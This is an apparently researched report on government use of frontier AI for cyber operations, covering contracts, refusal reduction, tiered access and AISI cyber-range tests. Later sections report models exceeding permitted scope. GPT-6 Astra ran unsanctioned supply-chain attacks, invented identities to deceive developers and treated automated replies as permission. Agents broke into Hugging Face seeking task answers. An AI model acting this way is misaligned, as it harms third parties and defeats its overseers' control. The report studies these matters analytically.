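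The court's reasoning may matter more to other suppliers than the outcome. The majority cited both the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude and the terms of its contract, and OpenAI also trains restrictions into its models. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a developer whose model refuses lawful cyber work has a reason to reduce those refusals before anyone asks. This is an inference from the ruling, and there is no public sign that the department has threatened another supplier this way.

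### What a developer can see

Even if the department accepts a restriction, someone has to notice when a user breaks it. The California court describes much weaker monitoring for Claude Gov than for Anthropic's commercial models. A system records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy.

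This description serves Anthropic's interests, but the government had an equally strong interest in contradicting it and could not do so. The government had claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but then abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The description is therefore fairly good evidence about Claude Gov, though not about other developers' models.

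It conflicts with *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which the blogger thezvi wrote in the days after the talks collapsed, relying partly on private sources. That post says Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests outright, and that Anthropic had engineers at the customer's side who could monitor queries. The engineers might explain part of the difference, because a cleared employee can see things on a customer's network that never reach the company's own systems. The two accounts contradict each other on the classifiers, and the court record is the better source.

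The appeals court's majority did not treat the lack of a kill switch as decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the department can't keep using old models indefinitely. A developer in this position can therefore influence the next model without knowing how anyone is using the current one.

In practice Anthropic seems to depend on what people tell it about how its models are used. According to press reports in the court record, it raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the 3 January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested to the court that the episode was a misunderstanding. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Michael had treated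 an executive's question about one operation as grounds for distrusting the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask similar questions.

### What embedded engineers change

OpenAI's arrangement puts its own engineers closer to the work. Altman presented them as a way to keep the models secure. The contract amendment of 27 February also assigns them to help government employees set up and use the system.

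An OpenAI engineer who works beside government users might notice that they are asking for something the company has excluded, or that a classifier has stopped working. She might also help an operator get the model to do tasks it tends to refuse, and this could add more to an agency's capability than any change in the contract. Because her security clearance would limit what she could pass on, she could raise a problem with officials and cleared colleagues, but possibly not with the executives who would have to decide whether to withdraw the service.

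The same amendment has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section may let OpenAI inspect records of use, or it may only set out how the department supervises the system. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. But OpenAI's was the only contract for work on classified networks that The Intercept had received, so the other companies' classified contracts might contain one too.

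Around the time of the classified agreements in May, hundreds of Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They warned that harmful use could happen without their knowledge, according to the Miami Herald.

### Inspectors, Congress and the courts

Government inspectors and congressional committees can demand classified records that no company or journalist has a right to see, but it is less certain how much they can learn from them. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, argues that the military often hides from Congress and the public whether its use of AI follows the laws of war. Because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon may not have the data to monitor them properly. The centre also reports that the department has sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

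If an agency keeps the risk scores in Claude Gov, an inspector could start with the highest-scoring prompts and ask which operation each one belonged to. It isn't public whether anyone reviews the scores, or how well they would separate an unauthorised attack from an authorised one.

According to The Vanguard USA, senators have proposed a bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. This would help most where the supplier still runs the service, but would do little for a model like Claude Gov, because its developer can't see the incidents it would have to report.

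The department also relies on the developers to tell it about risk. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were to forecast the dangers of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting. Her objection is reasonable, but an independent assessor would need access to both the model and the classified record of its use. No organisation outside government has publicly claimed to have both.

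Courts have been reluctant to supervise the department's choices. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtains AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But lawsuits have produced much of the best public evidence about these arrangements. Anthropic's lawsuit brought to light the permission for offensive cyber operations and the hidden risk scores, and The Intercept's lawsuit brought to light the "minimal refusal rates" clause.

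### Access through a contractor

All of these checks depend on only approved people having access to the model. In 2026, unauthorised users got into Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities, through a third-party contractor, according to *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. That source is an AI-generated summary of press reports in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

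The summary doesn't include the names of the contractor or the users, or what they did with the model. The monitor classed the event as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage described no actual harm. The NSA and other agencies were using Mythos at the time, but nothing in the summary suggests that the outsiders got access through a government system.

The case is therefore weak evidence about government versions, but it shows a gap in how developers control access. Even a developer that vets a customer carefully depends on the security of every company that handles the model in between. Claude reached the Defense Department through such companies. A classified network keeps out strangers on the internet, but it doesn't stop a contractor's employee who has an account from misusing it, and the developer might never find out. An intruder would also get more help from a version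 that refuses less.

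## How is a model made to refuse less, and does that make it more capable?

A developer can make a model refuse less by changing its instructions, by narrowing or switching off the classifiers around it, or by training it further on the customer's kind of work. Only training changes the model, so the other two methods can't add skill. They affect how much of the model's existing skill a user can use, although that alone can decide whether the user completes a task.

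### What each change achieves

Developers and their business customers can place standing instructions ahead of whatever a user types. The instructions might state that the users test a bank's systems professionally and list the machines they may attack. This change takes the least work because nobody has to retrain the model, but it works only as far as the developer has trained the model to act on such instructions. A developer can also train one model to treat different people differently. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general model, which applies separate safety boundaries to users under 18. The same approach could relax restrictions for verified officials without a separate model.

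A developer can switch classifiers off for one customer and leave them on for everyone else, but the model will still refuse requests it was trained to refuse. The developer has to retrain the model to reduce those refusals, which costs more and can also make the model more or less capable.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how often four versions of OpenAI's models responded to requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits into one attack. Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defenders. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, and its upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained for security work.

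| Version | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Screening of cyber requests removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Older model, trained for security work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Sol, trained further for security work | 95.0% |

Almost all of the drop in refusals came from further training. Removing the screening had almost no effect, because Sol had been trained to refuse and turned down nearly every request even without it. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for a program to get past the protection on a Mac's stored passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed, while the other three versions refused, including the older model that OpenAI had already trained for such work.

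These percentages measure willingness, because a request counts as completed if the model responded to it, whether or not the result would have worked. OpenAI also designed the test to show the drop in refusals, and chose requests from the more aggressive kinds of security work. Daybreak Blue may help far more with malware analysis or incident response, where the screening can block a request the model would have answered.

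### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos is for customers the company has approved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls them "two configurations" of a single model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released earlier models in this class the same way, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

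*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's additional safeguards include classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building advanced AI. Anthropic warned that these precautions were imperfect and could make Fable 5 perform worse than it should. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to behave well but did not consider it safe for general use.

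Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a difference between their scores on a cyber test should come from the safeguards rather than from skill. A customer who moves from Fable to Mythos is allowed to do more with the same skills. A test of Mythos therefore gives a good idea of what Fable could do for someone who got around its classifiers, but a poor result from Fable could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the test triggered a classifier.

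Results for Mythos and Fable are easy to mix up. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the June pair, Anthropic corrected several figures in which Fable's results were labeled "Mythos". Such an error matters little on a test that triggers no safeguards, but on a cyber test it could lead a reader to think a model is weak when its safeguards blocked it.

Mythos has also become more widely available. Anthropic first gave an early version to a small group of organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. By August it had put Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product and planned to add it to other companies' defence tools, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for later Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program. A government agency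 with Mythos therefore has a model that many vetted companies can also use.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI takes a different approach in Daybreak Red. On 5 November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further to find software flaws, test whether attackers could exploit them and help fix them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as more capable than its predecessors and better at staying within the limits researchers set.

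OpenAI claims that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which takes the sentence from the trade publication CyberScoop. If this is right, the training made the model more skilled as well as less likely to refuse. The published scores suggest that refusing less accounted for more of the improvement, at least for users who want working attacks.

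*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, refused all of them. The benchmark seems to have only about 20 tasks, since OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber failed just one. Astra scored zero because OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably than earlier models, so its score doesn't measure its ability. A general model can therefore become less useful to an attacker while its underlying skill grows.

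The gap narrows where Astra does attempt the work. On a test of attacks on websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of what there was to find and Astra 32%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language report. If Astra refused some of the ExploitGym tasks, the difference in skill is smaller than the difference in scores.

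The previous specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym. Astra scored about ten points higher before any specialised training, and that training added about six more. On this test, a newer general model contributed more than specialisation did. An agency that can get refusals removed from the latest general model may do better than one that waits for a specialist built on an older model. GPT-6 Cyber may soon be such a specialist, because OpenAI published a system card for the newer GPT-6.2 twelve days after releasing GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)).

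Specialised training doesn't always help. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on finding severe new flaws, but OpenAI found that it did worse on a test that also scored the written report's quality. OpenAI thinks this is because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits, when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Since GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, some of its advantage elsewhere may come from using more computing time on each problem.

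An older comparison suggests a larger gain. TestingCatalog, a site that covers AI products, reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for the general GPT-5.5. The 39.5% is not comparable with GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%, because by August OpenAI was using its own new version of the test. On that version, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In OpenAI's most striking result, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same testing system. But Sol is a general model from the previous generation, so the increase combines the effects of a better underlying model, specialised training and fewer refusals. Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much each contributed.

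OpenAI ran these tests itself, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. Mozilla provided some outside confirmation when it rated 81 of the flaws the model found in its Firefox browser as high severity. That supports the claim that the model is skilled, but not that it is more skilled than Astra.

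OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. A model with this rating can find unknown flaws of any severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Astra, the general model, had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It was therefore already at the top of the scale before the extra training, though most of its users could use little of that ability.

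### Who gets the looser versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both sort vetted users into tiers. The table shows the tiers as the companies described them between August and November 2026.

| Tier | What users get | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | General models with safeguards suited to defensive work, such as finding flaws, malware analysis and incident response | Approved individuals and organisations |
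| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Cyber-specialised models for authorised exploit development and security testing | Approved individuals and organisations; selected customers first for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on defensive work | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The same models, with fewer blocks on authorised test attacks and offensive tools | Organisations, with up to 75 users |
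| Anthropic Specialized Access | The same models, for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, with up to 25 users |

A customer that moves up from OpenAI's Daybreak Blue to Daybreak Red gets a different model, which may be better at some tasks and worse at others, whereas a customer that moves up Anthropic's tiers keeps the same models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data or devices in every tier, and warns approved users that the model or its classifiers may still block permitted work. OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber's help with requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services.

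Government teams can join. Anthropic asks an official red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to test them) for its size, its leader's name and evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. It doesn't require proof of a corporate security programme, as it does from a company's own team. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for agencies with limited resources. This seems more likely to help a city's water utility than a well-funded military command.

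Anthropic's programme is unsuited to espionage or sabotage. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and work for anyone else needs separate approval. Each test also requires the target's advance consent, which a foreign ministry would not give to a rival's intelligence service. Permission for offensive operations would have to come from a separately negotiated policy, like the one that applied to the Defense Department's use of Claude.

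The US government also works with Anthropic to review every application for the company's top tier, so officials can learn who wants the least restricted access and perhaps influence who gets it. Anthropic has set no target for how long these reviews take, while its targets are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access.

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA attributes this complaint to TechCrunch. OpenAI's own results support it for advanced work, since Sol completed only 2% of the sensitive requests through Blue, and Astra refused a whole benchmark. The complaint is harder to judge for everyday defence.

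### How often models refuse

Published refusal rates vary so widely that a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. FitzGerald and colleagues asked models about military matters and found outright refusal rates of up to 98.2%. They also counted answers that avoided the question without openly declining, which made up between 0% and 21.3% of responses, depending on the model. An evaluator who searches only for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss these answers.

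*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions on topics such as rules of engagement, produced almost the opposite result: none of the 20 models tested refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The two results are compatible because FitzGerald and colleagues looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, while *ARMOR 2025* largely tests whether a model knows how soldiers should behave, and models seldom have reason to refuse such questions.

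The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to come on the questions that matter most to a military user, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. The refusal rate on such questions can therefore be high even when the average is low. Requests about hacking may well follow the same pattern, since refusals in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders also varied widely with the task.

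### What refusals cost over a long task

Refusals matter more when a model works alone for many steps, because one refusal can stop everything that follows. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing at each step of a 20-step task, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never refusing during the task. Lowering the chance of refusal at each step to 1% raises that figure to about 82%.

A run without refusals can still fail because the model makes a mistake or the target is too well defended. Suppose such runs succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is then the chance of a run having no refusals multiplied by 60%. The last column assumes the harness may repeat each refused request once.

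| Chance of refusal per step | Runs with no refusal | Overall success | Overall success with one retry per refused step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Without retries, removing a 5% chance of refusal at each step nearly triples the success rate on a 20-step task, although the model is no more skilled than before. The effect grows with the length of the task. Over 100 steps, a 1% refusal rate does roughly the same damage, and the model gets through about 37% of runs.

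The calculation assumes that each refusal is independent. Real refusals probably cluster, because a model that refuses one step of an attack is likely to refuse the next. In the extreme case, the model refuses every step in 5% of runs and no steps in the other 95%. The average refusal rate per step is still 5%, but overall success is 57%.

Clustering also affects how much a retry helps. If refusals are random, a single retry recovers nearly all the lost success, as the table shows. If the model refuses because of what the step involves, it will probably refuse again. The operator could instead restart the whole run. With independent refusals at 5% per step, three complete runs give about a 52% chance of at least one success, compared with 94% for a model that never refuses. But on a real network, each new attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. It also gives the developer more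 activity to examine, if the developer can see any of it.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber left 5% of sensitive requests unanswered. If a task contained five such requests and refusals were independent, the model would answer all five about 77% of the time. GPT-5.5-Cyber would do so about 6% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured responses to requests, not steps within a long run, where a model may react differently to the same words.

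Many steps in an intrusion, such as reading files, look harmless. When a model does refuse a step, a skilled person can do it by hand or give it to another model, so the refusal delays the operation but doesn't stop it. Permissive versions should therefore help most where a state wants models to work for long periods without supervision, and least where experts already use a model as an adviser.

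### What else the training changes

Training a model to refuse less could make it worse at other things. FitzGerald and colleagues removed many of the refusals from a military version of an open-weight OpenAI model. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. That is a small loss for a military user, but the result comes from one small model, and scores on military tasks don't measure whether the altered model would also help more readily with fraud or murder. The researchers favour building closed military models through deeper specialised training, aiming for no refusals and better accuracy.

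A model can refuse less without helping with more harmful requests if its developer teaches it to tell them apart from harmless ones. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also handles harmful ones more safely. The same could be true of a government version such as Claude Gov, so a lower refusal rate alone doesn't show how much more harm a model would help with.

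A model trained to attack may also be less careful about whom it attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from misalignment, where the model pursues aims its users didn't intend. It tests for this with a version of ExploitGym that includes a honeypot, a service outside the permitted scope that the model could exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and never when OpenAI added safety instructions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

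A model can therefore become more capable of attacks and still follow its instructions more closely. But the comparison is between two security-trained models, so it can't show whether security training makes a model more likely to exceed its instructions than the general model it came from. GPT-6 Cyber's training may also have prepared it for the honeypot test. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for answers to their assigned task. The Vanguard USA reports that the model's training included a simulation of the same incident. The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

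Better obedience would make such a model safer for a company testing its own network. It would also make the model more useful to a state attacking another network, because commanders want an attack to hit the chosen target without spreading to others or revealing the operation. Training a model to stay in scope protects the systems its user has placed off limits, and in an offensive operation the attacker decides which systems those are.

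## What can frontier models do in cyber tests when the safeguards are off?

Tests of frontier models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are the closest public evidence of what a state with relaxed access could do. In April 2026, one model broke through a small, weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models were breaking through a much harder network every time.

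AISI wants to know what a model can do, even if the public version would refuse. It therefore tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that disabling the developers' cyber classifiers was standard in this work. Claude Gov is the closest to this set-up among the publicly known government versions, because its monitoring system records risk scores but can't block a prompt. OpenAI keeps its classifiers on its classified service, so an agency using that service might get less out of the same model than AISI did.

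### The Last Ones

According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, The Last Ones is a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. To finish it, a model must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The models used a standard harness with common security-testing tools, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

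Claude Mythos Preview, the early version from Project Glasswing, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A run that stalls at step 22 fails as a fully automated attack, but it might still be useful to a state with skilled operators, who could take over where the model stopped.

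Long attacks are harder for models than the individual skills they involve. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that each test one skill. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* doesn't state whether Anthropic's safeguards were off, although the institute's usual practice suggests they were. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The count of three successes therefore depends partly on the limit AISI chose.

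In May a newer saved version (checkpoint) of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 in its first test, and that AISI cautioned this might not reflect what public users would get. Tech Jack Solutions reported that GPT-5.5 reached 3 of 10 in May, but the site could not check that figure against AISI's own page.

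Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so luck alone could explain the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints. The May tests on another range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of progress. This range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In April the older checkpoint got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

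AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. The designers of The Last Ones range had planted its weaknesses in a sequence, so there was always a way through to find. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Mythos 5, and AISI needed a harder test.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The company's corporate, management and research systems are in separate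 Windows domains, which are groups of machines administered together. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, has a dedicated machine for its most powerful accounts, and runs automated protection on its computers.

AISI planted no route through this network and knew of none, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers had missed. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and gave it no other guidance.

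AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table also includes run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which took them from the institute, and median times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

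| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These samples are also small, so a model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve runs. But luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and Sol. Sol had recently done best on The Last Ones, the easier range, so a good score there was a poor guide to performance on the harder one.

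The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests that the models were solving unfamiliar problems and not just following known steps, which matters to a state because its most valuable targets seldom have well-known weaknesses.

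Both Astra models are general-purpose, so AISI got these results without the extra security training that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, but it is unclear which safeguards this included, because Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench even without OpenAI's classifiers that screen cyber requests. AISI may have had a version with weaker trained refusals, or Astra may have been more willing to attack a simulated network than to answer the benchmark's requests. An agency that had only the classifiers removed could expect similar results only if the second explanation is right.

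Several features of the range made it easier than a well-run company network. The most important was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing ones. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they could have broken in. An intelligence agency might get its first access another way, such as through an insider or an earlier intrusion, so the abilities AISI tested may be the more useful ones to it. The next version of Zero Energy will test models both with and without this initial access.

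AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range had no security team to notice an attack and respond, no cloud services, no real users and little of the old equipment that builds up in a working company. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins, so success on Zero Energy may not carry over to them.

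Other choices probably held the models back. They worked without internet access or human help, and AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, so it calls its findings a minimum. That description is fair for the models' ability to find a path through an internal network, but less so for a complete attack from outside, because the router mistake may have let the models skip some of the hardest work.

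### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, offers a wider comparison, with tests of 18 American and Chinese models. It urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents for both attack and defence. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US military and intelligence agencies, so it stands to gain if officials find the results alarming.

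The Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws, including previously unreported ones, in finished software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through a seven-stage attack on a live company-style network, with and without login details at the start. Booz Allen scored the attacks from the network's own records, not from the models' accounts of what they had done. This is a strength of the method because a model's output can describe a success that never happened.

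Claude Mythos came first with scores of 74 and 86, for an index of 80. Booz Allen found that only one of the 18 models could carry out a complete attack on its own, although all but one got into the network. It also found that four models reached full control of the domain, which is normally the last of its seven stages. A complete attack must therefore require something more, perhaps reaching that stage under both starting conditions. The claim that only one model can carry out a complete attack depends heavily on this definition.

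Booz Allen later tested newer models and issued an addendum that supersedes its original ranking of 18 models, so that ranking now has limited value. A low rank would also be hard to interpret without knowing the state of each model's safeguards. The firm's finding about harnesses is likely to stay relevant longer. It concluded that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because a good harness can greatly increase what the model achieves. AISI made a similar point about its own results.

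### Attacks outside the permitted targets

A state needs a model to attack only the intended target. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had often failed to do this. The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers off, and watched for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

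The model invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The set-up was partly at fault, since a clear refusal might have stopped some of the attacks. An agency could have an officer answer these requests, but having to answer every one would lose some of the benefit of a model that works alone for many hours.

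OpenAI's tests, by contrast, found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that in one set of OpenAI's figures, Astra went out of scope 0% of the time and Sol 48%. Both sets of results can be right, because tests differ in which forbidden actions they make tempting. A low rate in one test therefore gives an agency little assurance about a quite different operation.

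AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. But similar behaviour has occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, in a test that gave models live internet access, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. It did not explain how they could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during the same incident.

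Milder forms of the problem are common. Every model that AISI examined for cheating took prohibited or out-of-scope actions in some of AISI's cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of the tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

For a state, such an attack could do more harm than a failed operation. Tampering with widely used software could damage companies in allied countries or at home, and anyone who inspects the code might discover the operation. If each run had an independent 29.2% chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one in ten runs would be about 97%. This calculation only illustrates how a moderate risk grows over repeated runs. Real rates would depend on the task and the instructions, and AISI's clearer instructions seem to have helped.

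The usual protections are also poorly suited to offensive work. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but an agency that wants help with attacks may need them removed. Testers can contain a model by cutting it off from the internet, but an agency attacking a foreign network has to give it access to at least the target. The agency would then depend more on network controls, close supervision and the model following instructions. AISI warns that containment and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

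### Real networks with people watching

The tests show that, with safeguards off, the best models can plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated company network without human help. They provide much less evidence about whether a model could do so undetected. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, so setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy added automated protection, but nobody was monitoring the network. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent security team a long time to notice it and disconnect the machines.

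According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade such a team, or proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

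The uncertainty is therefore greatest for the targets that states care about most. An unassisted model may already be able to breach a poorly maintained supplier, but a foreign defence ministry probably has monitoring and specialist staff that no public range has reproduced. Zero Energy also ended once the model obtained an administrator's credentials, whereas a spy would need to find the right files, extract them and perhaps stay hidden for months.

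Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for weaknesses in ordinary commercial products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Gooding reports that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Astra can therefore find flaws that matter outside a simulation, but Irregular's results don't cover the further step of using one against a live, monitored network.

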